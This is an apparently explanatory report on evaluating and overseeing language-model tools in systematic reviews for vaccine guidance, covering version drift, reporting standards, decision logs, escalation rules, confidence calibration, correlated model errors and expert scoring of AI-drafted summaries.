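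Some larger models' results vary widely between runs. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, a test on infections around artificial joints, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same results in both rounds of full-text screening, with a kappa of 0.839 against the human decisions. GPT-5 Pro's kappa was 0.399 in one round and 0.920 in the other. A team that ran GPT-5 Pro only once could have judged it either nearly as good as people or useless, depending on the round.

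Changing the model version can affect results as much as repeating the run, and a newer version isn't always better. On the smaller of Hida and colleagues' two reviews, Gemini 1.5 Flash classified 82 percent of papers correctly, compared with 73 percent for version 2.0 and 75 percent for version 2.5. On the other review, all three scored between 75 and 78 percent. In the gaze review that Figalová and colleagues studied, the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 84 percent of the known relevant records, compared with 77 percent for Gemini 3 Thinking, and kept fewer records overall.

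### When the vendor changes or withdraws a model

Fixed settings reduce variation but can't guarantee the same output. Computers run parts of a model's calculations at the same time, and small differences in timing and rounding can change the answer. A vendor can also alter a hosted model without changing its name. Figalová and colleagues used ordinary chat websites, which did not show the complete version behind each run. One of the models in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* is named "mistral-large-latest", which refers to different versions over time, so the paper's supplement lists the model versions, prompts and settings.

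| What the team has | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed prompt, settings and version name | Reduce variation between runs | Guarantee identical output or rule out hidden changes |
| Archived outputs | Check past decisions, recalculate results and compare a new model with the old one | Find out how a withdrawn model would have judged a new study |
| Its own copy of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) | Run the same model for years | Make the model accurate |

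Yamoah and colleagues released their model, data and code, so other teams can run the same model. A hosted model may be the better choice if it misses fewer studies, because finding the right studies matters more to the committee than getting identical output.

Version changes cause the most trouble in a living review, where the team screens new studies every few months. The team should test its tool again if:

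- the vendor replaces or withdraws the version the team tested
- the team changes the prompt, the batch size or the eligibility criteria
- the new studies differ from the ones in the test, for example because they are in another language or concern a new vaccine
- the tool starts giving different answers on a stored set of records

The stored set could contain 100 relevant and 400 irrelevant records from earlier rounds, which the team runs through the tool before each update. Suppose the old model found 96 of the 100 relevant records and its replacement finds 97. The archived outputs show that the new model found three studies the old one had missed but missed two it had found. If both of those missed studies took place in care homes, the new model may be worse at finding care-home studies, even though its total is higher. But the two misses may also be due to ordinary variation between runs,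 so the team should run the new model several times before deciding.

The stored set should also include some recent records that people have only just screened, because a newer model may have trained on the published review.

If none of these conditions applies, the check on the stored set is enough. A full retest for every monthly update would use up much of the time the tool saves. A sensible routine is to stay with one version until the vendor announces that it will withdraw that version or a clearly better model appears, and to test the replacement while the old one still works.

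### What authors have to report

The joint policy of Cochrane and its partners includes a protocol template in which authors record the tool's name, version, date and developer, the task, any customisation, the evidence that justifies using the tool, and its known limitations. In the finished review, Flemyng and colleagues also want authors to comment on how each limitation could affect the findings, and to declare their interests in the tool and who funds it. Authors should publish prompts, outputs, data and code "wherever possible and practical".

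Authors could meet all of these requirements without explaining why they excluded a particular study. The template describes the tool as a whole, so they still need a log of individual decisions.

Most health journals also expect authors to follow PRISMA 2020, a checklist for reporting systematic reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* calls PRISMA's recommendations on AI the most detailed of the reporting standards. Authors who use a classifier for screening should report the software and version, how they used and trained it, and whether anyone validated it. If a tool ranks the records, they should report the screening rules. PRISMA also covers automation in searching, data extraction, and ratings of bias and certainty. But it came out before ChatGPT, and its advice on AI is mostly about screening.

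Holst and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, proposed 14 additional items as an extension of PRISMA called PRISMA-trAIce. Five members of the PRISMA Executive, which oversees official extensions, objected in a letter, *PRISMA-trAIce: A Name Without Endorsement* (Moher, Page and colleagues, 2026). Authors can still use the items as a reminder of what to report, but they shouldn't present them as an official PRISMA standard.

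The journal Research Synthesis Methods has stricter rules, but only for papers that evaluate AI methods. Authors must give the version and access date of any commercial model, make all datasets public and supply code that runs. They must also report their random seeds, the numbers that let others repeat a random step such as drawing a sample. A team that wants to publish a test of its screening tool in the journal should save these details from the start, because it may not be able to recover them later.

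*GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2026) has 49 items on AI for people who develop health guidelines. Under the checklist, developers should document every use of AI in finding and analysing evidence, and how people validated the extracted data. They should also state which parts of the certainty assessment had AI help, separate what AI and people contributed to each recommendation, and set criteria for keeping, changing or dropping a tool.

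Marques-Cruz and colleagues tried the checklist on a set of guidelines for allergic rhinitis whose developers had used AI. The guidelines fulfilled 14 of the 25 items that applied. For example, the developers had not considered conflicts of interest related to AI. A member of the guidelines' own steering group did the assessment after most of the work was complete, so this test doesn't show whether the checklist would have improved the guidelines or how much time using it would have taken.

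### How ReviewPilot records its decisions

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that produces much of this log automatically. The system saves each search as it ran, with the settings, the number of results and any errors, and gives a reason for every duplicate it removes.

During screening, ReviewPilot's model writes one sentence naming the rule that decided the case and chooses one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". ReviewPilot excludes a study only if the label is "probably exclude" or "definitely exclude". If the model fails to answer, ReviewPilot keeps the study, which is safer than the default in Yamoah and colleagues' program.

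The model must also quote the title or abstract. ReviewPilot flags an exclusion if it can't find the quotation or match the rule to the confirmed criteria, but the study remains excluded, so the review loses it if nobody checks the flag. It would be safer to keep flagged studies until a person has looked at them.

A researcher who overturns a decision must select a rule and give a reason, and the original decision stays in the history. If she changes the criteria, ReviewPilot marks the later results as outdated until someone reruns them. In the booster example, these marks would show which results came from the old prompt, but not that the new prompt contradicted the protocol.

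Xue and colleagues tested ReviewPilot on 5,614 records about four infectious diseases, 854 of which experts had included. They compared it with AgentSLR, another agent system, and with a single plain prompt. ReviewPilot had the highest F1 score on all three models they tried. However, they averaged F1 over included and excluded studies, so a tool can score well by excluding irrelevant records even if it misses more of the relevant ones. The sensitivities in this table follow from their published figures.

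| Model | Single prompt: sensitivity (records kept) | AgentSLR | ReviewPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 91% (35%) | 90% (33%) | 89% (27%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95% (45%) | 91% (33%) | 87% (26%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97% (54%) | 96% (42%) | 91% (29%) |

With every model, ReviewPilot left people the fewest records to read but missed the largest number of relevant studies, about 77 to 109 of the 854. Xue and colleagues refined the system using scores on these same records and ran each test only once, so ReviewPilot might do worse on a new review.

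The results for data extraction are better. ReviewPilot's F1 score was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than the single prompt's, but its answers were much easier to trace. In 70 to 71 percent of cases, the full answer was correct and at least one quotation given with it appeared in the paper, compared with 53 to 56 percent for the single prompt and 41 to 45 percent for AgentSLR. ReviewPilot labels quotations found in the paper "verified", which is misleading because the software checks only that the words are there.

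Xue and colleagues also used the system for two complete reviews of how people use language models. Researchers inspected 22 screening decisions in each review and reinstated three studies in one and four in the other. They had deliberately chosen many cases that looked doubtful, so the numbers don't give an error rate, but they show that people used the log to correct mistakes.

### How much to publish

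Publishing the whole log would let a critic of a booster recommendation look up any excluded study and see why it was left out, without relying on the review team's cooperation. That is a strong reason to publish all of it, but there are also legitimate reasons to withhold some of it.

A log of data extraction may contain the full text of hundreds of papers, because the team sent that text to the model. Copyright usually prevents the team from republishing the papers, but the team can publish each paper's identifier with a page number and a short quotation. Anyone with access to the paper can then check the extracted value.

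A manufacturer may give an agency unpublished trial results on condition that they stay private. Sending them to a hosted model could break that agreement even if no log is published, so the agency should settle this with the manufacturer before sending them. It can then keep the full log for an independent auditor and publish a version without the confidential entries, marking each removal.

Reviewers also deserve some anonymity, because people may hesitate to overturn a tool's decision if a newspaper could later blame them for it. The public version of the record can use codes such as "Reviewer 2", as long as the organisation keeps a list matching the codes to names.

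Some vendors keep their prompts secret. The review team can record only the product version, the instructions the team gave and the output, so nobody outside the company can fully reconstruct the screening. For a vaccine recommendation, that is a good reason to prefer a more open tool that performs about as well.

Workload is the weakest objection to keeping a full record, provided software does the logging. Saving 10,000 model answers takes almost no effort. Writing explanations takes time, so the team should ask for them selectively. At 20 seconds each, explaining 8,500 exclusions would take reviewers about 47 hours, while explaining only the 300 decisions they changed would take less than two.

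If a team publishes every decision, future models may also train on the answers. A team that expects to test new tools on the same review can keep the decisions on a few hundred records private from everyone but an auditor until those tests are over.

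## Deciding when a case must go to an expert

A review team that can't check everything an AI tool produces needs rules for choosing what to check. Escalation means passing a case from the tool to a named person when a stated condition applies. A case can be a screening decision, an extracted number or a drafted conclusion. The condition may be a sign that the tool misread a study or that the evidence is too weak to support a recommendation.

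### Uncertain evidence and an uncertain tool

Careful reading can't remove uncertainty in the evidence itself. There may be only one small study, the studies may all be biased, or their results may conflict. Uncertainty about the tool's reading is the chance that it misread the studies, which a person can usually resolve by checking the papers. The table gives invented examples from a booster review.

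| | Tool read the studies correctly | Tool misread the studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | Four large trials agree, and the tool reports fewer admissions | The tool swaps the two groups and confidently reports more admissions |
| **Weak evidence** | There is one small study, and the tool rates certainty very low | The tool counts one small study as three because it appeared in three papers, and rates certainty moderate |

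The tool should give two ratings, one for the certainty of the evidence and one for the chance that it read the studies correctly. With only a single "low confidence" rating, nobody knows whether to reopen the paper or consult the committee. If the tool is right that the evidence is weak, rechecking its work won't help, and the committee has to decide what to recommend. A rule that escalates only low-confidence answers would also miss cases where the tool swapped a study's groups but was confident in its answer, an error a reviewer could correct in minutes.

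Tools also seem more likely to make errors when the evidence is weak. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions about the reviews' conclusions. The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to pick a more definite answer. Their accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. A prompt that told them to consider study design and grade the evidence didn't remove this pattern.

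The best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62 percent of the questions correctly. It scored 92 percent when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41 percent when none did. The test's design partly explains that gap, because DeepSeek V3 also judged whether each study agreed, so misreading a study could lower both the measured agreement and the model's score. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may answer "uncertain" more readily.

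### What calibration measures

A tool is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the decisions it makes with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent should be correct. To measure this, testers group decisions by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*, *a*ᵦ is the share of that group that is correct, and *c*ᵦ is the group's average confidence. Suppose a tool makes 800 decisions with 95 percent confidence and gets 90 percent of them right. It makes another 200 with 70 percent confidence and gets 65 percent right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.05. Testers also use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Lower values are better on both measures.

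To decide which cases to send to an expert, a team needs confidence scores that tend to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A tool that gives every decision 95 percent confidence and gets 95 percent right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which 5 percent are wrong. Another tool might give its correct answers 99 percent confidence and its wrong ones 97 percent. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but a team could find all of them by checking the lowest-scored answers first.

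### How well confidence scores find errors

The simplest score is the confidence a model outputs when prompted for it. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, prompted eight models for a decision and a confidence between 0 and 1 on every abstract in two mental-health reviews. Calibration errors, measured against the final lists of included studies, ranged from 0.38 to 0.79.

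These poor figures don't establish that the models were overconfident. GPT-5 made the right decision on 97 percent of abstracts in the larger review, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.43. Either GPT-5 gave low confidence to thousands of correct decisions, or the calculation compared confidence with whether a study belonged in the review instead of with whether the decision was correct.

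Godhwani and Benrimoh also averaged the confidence of two models, which improved calibration but didn't help find studies. In the larger review, Grok 4 Fast alone found 31 of the 71 included studies, with a calibration error of 0.58. When GPT-5 nano checked its decisions and either model's vote was enough to keep a record, the error fell to 0.15, but the pair still found 31. Overall calibration barely reflects how a tool handles relevant studies when they are so rare. A tool that excluded all 7,741 abstracts with 99 percent confidence would have a calibration error below 0.001 and miss every relevant study.

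Stated confidence may be even less useful when a model reads whole papers. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), models that rated scientific papers gave confidence scores from 0.5 to 1.0 when they were given only the abstract. With the full text, nearly all the scores were between 0.7 and 1.0, whether or not the ratings were accurate. A rule that referred cases to an expert when confidence was below 0.7 would have referred almost none of them.

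Software can also look for hedging words such as "might", "unclear" and "borderline" in a model's explanation. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on eight drug reviews. The method flagged the 22 percent of records in which the model hedged or stated a confidence below "high". The model then rechecked those records with extra information from a separate classifier and reportedly changed none of its decisions.

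Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that language models can't recognise and correct their own doubtful decisions. But the amount of text they report processing casts doubt on whether the model took a second look at those decisions. A second request for 22 percent of records should have raised that amount by about a quarter, yet the average was 323 tokens (pieces of text) per record, compared with 324 for a single request. The count may have left out the second requests, or those requests may never have reached the model. In any case, a model's failure to change its answer doesn't mean that a person would have agreed with it.

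A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities don't depend on what the model writes about itself. If the model's answer must start with "include" or "exclude", the team can compare the probabilities of those two words and send the record to an expert when they are close. Many methods of this kind need access to the model's internal workings, which vendors may not provide.

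Direct tests on review tasks are hard to find, but Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested the same calculation on their classifier. Flagging records with a gap below 0.15 between the two probabilities selected 14.5 percent of all records and 21 percent of the relevant studies. A looser rule selected 42 percent of records and 53 percent of the relevant studies. Both rules did only a little better than picking records at random. They also counted relevant studies instead of the classifier's mistakes, so their test is indirect evidence about finding errors.

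### When agreement means a shared mistake

A team can also run a tool several times and record how often it gives its most common answer. This reveals unstable answers but not mistakes that the tool repeats in every run. For example, Yamoah and colleagues' model missed the same three relevant studies every time.

Disagreement between two models is a better signal that a case needs an expert. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* compared two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, on 391 data items. The models agreed on 342 items, and 94 percent of those answers were correct. On the other 49, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50 percent. An expert who checked only the disagreements would review 13 percent of the items and find 54 to 59 percent of a model's errors, depending on the model. The expert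 would miss about 20 errors among the answers on which the models agreed.

The researchers then showed each model the other's answer, and the models came to agree on 25 of the 49 items. Of those 25 answers, 76 percent were correct, so about six were wrong. A team that escalates only the remaining disagreements would miss those six, so it should send all the original disagreements to a person.

Two models can agree on a wrong answer because models often make the same mistakes. Vivekanantha and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 was wrong in 25 of 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 21. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect both models to be wrong in only one or two of the same fields, but both were wrong in 15. Comparing their answers would still show a problem in any of those fields where they gave different wrong answers. A confusing table or an ambiguous instruction can mislead both models,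 and their training data probably overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on general multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, so a second model from another company should help a little. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

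Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often failed to pick it. If 15 models each answered 80 percent of questions correctly and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

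Majority votes can also hide a disagreement that a person should see. Li and colleagues combined three models' extracted data by keeping any value that two of them shared or, if all three differed, the value with the highest stated confidence. For a number that enters a meta-analysis, a person should check the source paper whenever the models disagree.

### Checks that don't depend on a score

Missing full text is easy to detect because the log lists the files the tool opened. A case with missing full text should go to an expert even if the tool returns a confident answer from the abstract, because the tool didn't have all the evidence. The team should also record these papers separately from excluded ones. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, for example, counts papers that the reviewers couldn't obtain as access failures instead of ineligible studies.

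A source check fails if software can't find the tool's quotation in the paper, or if the quotation doesn't contain the extracted number. The check should catch invented quotations but will miss many common errors. If the tool leaves out a result, there may be no quotation to check, and a number from the wrong treatment group or time point can come with a genuine quotation.

To find a conflict with an earlier review, the team can compare the two pooled estimates. If the reviews share no studies, it calculates:

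*z* = (*y*₁ − *y*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

Here *y* is the logarithm of each risk ratio and *s* is its standard error. Suppose an earlier review found a risk ratio of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.84) and the new draft gives 0.97 (0.88 to 1.07). Then the absolute value of *z* is about 3, and anything above 2 is worth checking. The formula doesn't apply to an update, which includes many of the same studies, but the team can still escalate if the new estimate falls outside the old interval.

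The conflict may have arisen because the tool misread a trial, because the earlier review was wrong, or because a new variant made the vaccine less effective. It is hard to find good evidence on how often each explanation is right, so the team should record the cause of every conflict it investigates.

### How many cases to send

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. The team sends the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence scores to experts, and these contain 40 of the errors. The other 800 contain 10 errors, a rate of 1.25 percent, compared with 5 percent for all 1,000. If the experts correct 36 of those 40 errors, 14 remain, four in the reviewed decisions and ten in the rest.

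This works only because the confidence scores put most of the errors in the reviewed group. If confidence were uninformative, the 200 reviewed decisions would contain about 10 errors. At the same success rate, experts would correct nine of them, and 41 errors would remain in total. The middle row of the table shows the result if disagreement between two models identified errors as well as it did in the test of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude.

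| Signal | Sent to experts | Errors among them | Error rate in the rest | Errors left overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence | 200 | 40 | 1.25% | 14 |
| Two models disagree | 125 | 28 | 2.5% | 25 |
| Uninformative confidence | 200 | 10 | 5% | 41 |

To choose a cut-off, the team has to decide how much expert time it would spend to prevent one error. Let *p* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *c* the share of errors that experts correct, *L* the cost of an error and *K* the cost of checking one decision. A check is worthwhile if:

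*p* > *K* / (*cL*)

Suppose a check takes five minutes and experts correct 90 percent of errors. If the team would spend one hour to prevent an error, the cut-off is 5 / (0.9 × 60), or about 9 percent. If it would spend ten hours, the cut-off is about 0.9 percent. The next table continues the example with informative confidence and adds invented error counts for the decisions the experts didn't review.

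| Decisions, least confident first | Errors | Error rate | Expert time per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 40 | 20% | 28 minutes |
| Next 200 | 6 | 3% | 3 hours |
| Next 200 | 2 | 1% | 9 hours |
| Last 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 19 hours |

A research office making an evidence map might have experts check only the first 200. A vaccine committee willing to spend ten hours to prevent an error should have them check the first 600. The formula doesn't account for the risk that experts will change correct answers to wrong ones, which matters more as errors become rarer.

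The team needs real error rates for each group, which it can estimate by having people check a random sample from each. The distribution of the scores can't replace these checks. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) set its cut-off at 0.90, where the scores began to drop sharply, and kept 569 of 3,233 papers. That worked fairly well for finding software, with a recall of 91 percent against human decisions. But the point where scores drop doesn't reflect how much harm a missed study would do. About 400 papers scored between 0.25 and 0.90, and a person could have read their abstracts in just over three hours at 30 seconds each.

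Inclusions and exclusions also need different confidence cut-offs. A person will probably catch a wrong inclusion when reading the full text, but a wrong exclusion may never be found. The team might therefore accept an inclusion at 60 percent confidence but send an exclusion to an expert even at 95 percent.

### Triggers that apply whatever the confidence

Some errors would cost so much that no confidence score could justify skipping the check. If a committee would spend 10,000 hours of work to avoid giving everyone over 75 the wrong advice, the formula puts the cut-off at about one error in 100,000. No team could test a tool on enough similar cases to establish that. Li and colleagues apply a similar principle when they suggest matching the level of automation to the complexity and risk of each type of data. At least four conditions should always send a booster result to a person:

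- **It would reverse guidance.** The new estimate, or either end of its confidence interval, would lead the committee to change its current recommendation.
- **It suggests serious harm.** Deaths or life-threatening events are more common in the vaccinated group, or a serious side effect appears that current guidance doesn't mention. The team shouldn't wait for statistical significance, because a rare harm may not reach it until many people have had the vaccine.
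- **One study decides the answer.** The team removes each study in turn and recalculates the result. If removing one would change the conclusion, a person should check that study in full.
- **The evidence barely covers a group that the advice would affect.** For example, the recommendation would include care-home residents, but the studies had fewer than 100 of them.

These triggers would still matter if the tool never misread a paper, because an expert would still have to judge whether a result from healthy 76-year-olds applies to care-home residents.

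Many meta-analyses contain four studies or fewer, so one study will often decide the answer, and experts may object that such triggers will fire constantly. The team can limit the single-study trigger to the outcomes that drive the recommendation, and reuse an expert's assessment until the data change. It should still keep the trigger, because a single extraction error does the most damage when a conclusion rests on one study.

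### A rule for the booster review

The following rule is an example for a committee that meets in three weeks. The deadlines would be shorter in an outbreak.

| Trigger | Who receives the case | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of error above the cut-off, models disagree, source check fails or full text is missing | Second reviewer | 2 working days |
| Conflict with an earlier review, or one study decides the answer | Review statistician | 3 working days |
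| Result would reverse guidance | Review lead and a committee member | 3 working days |
| Possible serious harm | Vaccine-safety doctor | 24 hours |
| Too little evidence on an affected group | Doctor who treats that group | 5 working days |

The expert receives the trigger for the referral, the question she has to answer, the tool's answer, any competing answers, and the relevant page of the original paper. If the case concerns the evidence, she also receives the full results table and the current recommendation.

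The review lead can stop publication for any trigger. The vaccine-safety doctor can also stop it for a possible harm, without the lead's agreement. Only the person who stopped publication, or a deputy named in the protocol, can allow it to resume, and whoever does so must record why.

If nobody answers by the deadline, the case goes to the deputy and the affected result stays out of the draft. The exception is a possible serious harm, which the committee hears about within 24 hours, marked as unconfirmed, because holding back a warning could hurt people.

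Some existing software can supply part of what the expert needs. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser extension that stores an inclusion probability, a list of reasons and the supporting passages for each abstract, and shows them to reviewers beside the abstract. A person confirms the cut-off after the model has scored the records. The team would still have to add the triggers for referral, the deadlines and the names.

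### Measuring escalation

A missed escalation is a case that contained an error or met a mandatory trigger but didn't go to an expert. In the example with 1,000 decisions, the rule missed 10 of the 50 errors, or 20 percent. In a real review, the team has to estimate the number of missed errors by checking a sample of the cases it didn't escalate. If it checks 200 of the 800 and finds two errors, the true error rate among the 800 could plausibly be from 0.3 to 3.6 percent, or between 2 and 29 errors. Combining samples from several reviews would narrow the range. For mandatory triggers, the team can plant test cases, such as a made-up trial with extra deaths in the vaccinated group, and see whether they reach the right person in time.

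An escalation is needless if the tool was right and no mandatory trigger applied. In the same example, 160 of the 200 escalated decisions were needless, which is acceptable if each takes five minutes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* gives a real comparison. After two models had screened the abstracts, a person checked 303 records that the process would otherwise have kept, mainly because the models disagreed. The person kept 80 and removed 223, so only about a quarter of the checks left the outcome unchanged. An expert check that confirms a result that would reverse guidance isn't needless, because the committee needed the confirmation before acting.

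Delay is the time from the trigger to the expert's decision. The team should report the median delay, the longest delay and the number of missed deadlines, since one unanswered case can hold up the whole review. The 200 decisions in the example need nearly 17 hours of checking. One expert who can spend two hours a day on them would take more than eight working days, so meeting a two-day deadline would require five such experts. A team with only two should keep the mandatory triggers and either lengthen the deadline or send fewer of the cases where a mistake would do little harm.

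## How expert reviewers judge a draft

Evaluators have to test how well experts check drafts as well as what the tool produces, because escalation rules determine which cases an expert sees but can't ensure that she judges them well. When evaluators ask experts about a draft, they may be asking any of four questions.

| Question | How to answer it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do experts like the draft? | Ask them to rate it or choose between drafts | Whether it is true |
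| Is it correct? | Check its statements against the papers | Whether it is any use to the committee |
| Could they use it after correction? | Have them correct it, and time them | Whether errors remain |
| Is the final product better? | Compare finished reviews made with and without the tool | Whether the same holds for other teams and topics |

Fluent writing can make a draft appealing. Gartlehner and colleagues expect an increase in fully automated reviews that look sound but lack the critical evaluation that important decisions need.

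AI-drafted replies to patients' messages can be rated highly yet prove much less useful in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these replies. Raters often judged the AI replies to be at least as good as clinicians' own. But in real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all the drafts needed editing, and measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt their workload had eased. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch pilot in which 100 clinicians sent 919 messages. They started from the AI draft 58 percent of the time, but only about a quarter of all the messages kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

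People may like a draft for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small test in which GPT-3.5's replies scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but accuracy and relevance did not differ significantly.

Some evaluators try to measure usefulness by asking how much of a draft an expert would keep. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) calls this the effort preservation score. This score is a poor measure of effort for an evidence review, and timing the correction is better, because an expert might keep 99 percent of the text and still spend a day finding the one wrong number.

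### What experts thought of AI-written summaries

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara et al., 2026) reports one of the most detailed blinded comparisons. Ten specialists, with an average of 22 years' medical experience, each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. An AI system that searched PubMed and read abstracts answered each question three times, using a different model each time. Each specialist then scored all four answers to five of the other questions without knowing who had written them, which produced 200 assessments of 40 answers.

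| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Sonnet was about as correct as the specialists but scored 0.8 points lower for usefulness. Llama scored higher than GPT-4o for correctness but lower for usefulness. The specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, about twice as often as expected by chance.

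None of the differences between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, but with only ten questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference (for usefulness, *p* was 0.057). The specialists also knew that colleagues would judge their work, so they may have tried harder than usual.

Specialists complained mainly that the AI summaries misread studies, left out key concepts and omitted important references. They also disliked superficial text and lists of facts without interpretation. They valued practical details such as doses, and one found a GPT-4o summary more useful than the human one because it gave dosing ranges. Some of the complaints probably arose because the system relied on abstracts. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

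The British study *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) followed two reviews of how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity, from first search to final version. Two junior researchers worked separately, one without AI and the other with ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, Elicit and Consensus. The government clients judged the first draft written without AI to be stronger.

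| Hours spent | Human only | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first draft | 99.5 | 63.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

In a comparison by Egan and colleagues, the researcher using AI tools took 36 percent less time to reach a first draft but only 23 percent less to finish the review, so timing only the first draft would have overstated the saving. The team thought the finished reviews were similar in quality, although each included about 20 studies and only four appeared in both. They call the comparison a case study because only one researcher used each method, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from the effect of the person. The tools were from early 2024.

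Avis (2026) tested three kinds of AI tool across 19 rapid evidence products for development and diplomacy. The tools were promising in the early stages of research but of limited use for complex questions with many parts.

### A scoring sheet with faults that fail a draft

Lozano and colleagues' scorers took one point off for each flaw. Under this rule, a draft that reverses the result of the main trial can still get 9 out of 10 for correctness. A scoring sheet for public-health guidance needs a separate list of errors that fail a draft regardless of its total score.

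In the following example, scorers rate each of the first six criteria from 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 24. They also record how many minutes it takes to correct the draft.

| Criterion | What the scorer asks | Fault that fails the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does it include the studies and outcomes that matter? | It omits a study that would change the conclusion |
| Accuracy | Do the numbers and descriptions match the papers? | The main result has the wrong direction, group or time point |
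| Source support | Do the cited passages support the statements? | A main conclusion relies on a fabricated or retracted study |
| Appraisal | Does it give weaker studies less weight? | It presents seriously biased evidence as high certainty |
| Balance | Does it report harms and contrary results fairly? | It leaves out a serious harm that an included study reported |
| Stated uncertainty | Does the wording fit the confidence interval and certainty rating? | It presents an inconclusive result as proof of benefit or of no effect |
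| Effort to correct | How long does it take to bring the draft up to standard? | Correcting it takes longer than writing it from scratch |

Suppose a draft on boosters gets full marks for everything except balance, where it gets 1 for not mentioning that one trial found more heart inflammation in the vaccinated group. The draft fails despite a total of 21 out of 24. A second person should confirm any such fault against the paper, since one scorer's mistake could otherwise cause a good draft to be rejected.

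The sheet should describe what earns each score, with examples, and the scorers should practise on a few drafts whose scores don't count. The sheet also needs room for comments. One of the headache specialists said that "the metrics only get you so far", and many of the most informative complaints were in the comments. If evaluators want to know whether experts like a draft, they should ask at the end and leave the answer out of the total score.

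Careful scoring takes a lot of expert time. Lozano and colleagues' specialists spent more than 120 hours on their 200 assessments, an average of more than 36 minutes for each short summary. A team with little expert time should have its experts score a few drafts carefully rather than skim many.

### Blinding and independent scoring

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote a draft may look harder for faults, or excuse them. Hiding who wrote the draft reduces this risk, but its style can still reveal the author. The evaluators in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) removed the original templates, fonts and layouts from human-written papers before ten experts compared them with AI-written ones. Removing formatting can't disguise wording or length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about medicines, evaluators recognised 98.6 to 100 percent of the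 chatbot's answers as the chatbot's. Those answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'.

Setting the same word limit and reference format for every author helps hide who wrote each draft. Evaluators should also ask scorers to guess who wrote each draft and report how often they were right. The headache specialists identified the human summary 64 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance, so their blinding was only partly successful. Comparing the preferences of scorers who guessed right with those of scorers who guessed wrong would show whether the guess might have influenced the scores.

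At least two experts should score each draft before they discuss it, because a confident colleague can easily change a hesitant scorer's mind. The evaluators then calculate how well the scores agree. Ordinary kappa treats a gap of one point as seriously as a gap of four, so a weighted kappa is more suitable:

κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two experts' scores for the same draft. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between each of the first expert's scores and every one of the second's, which is the difference expected by chance.

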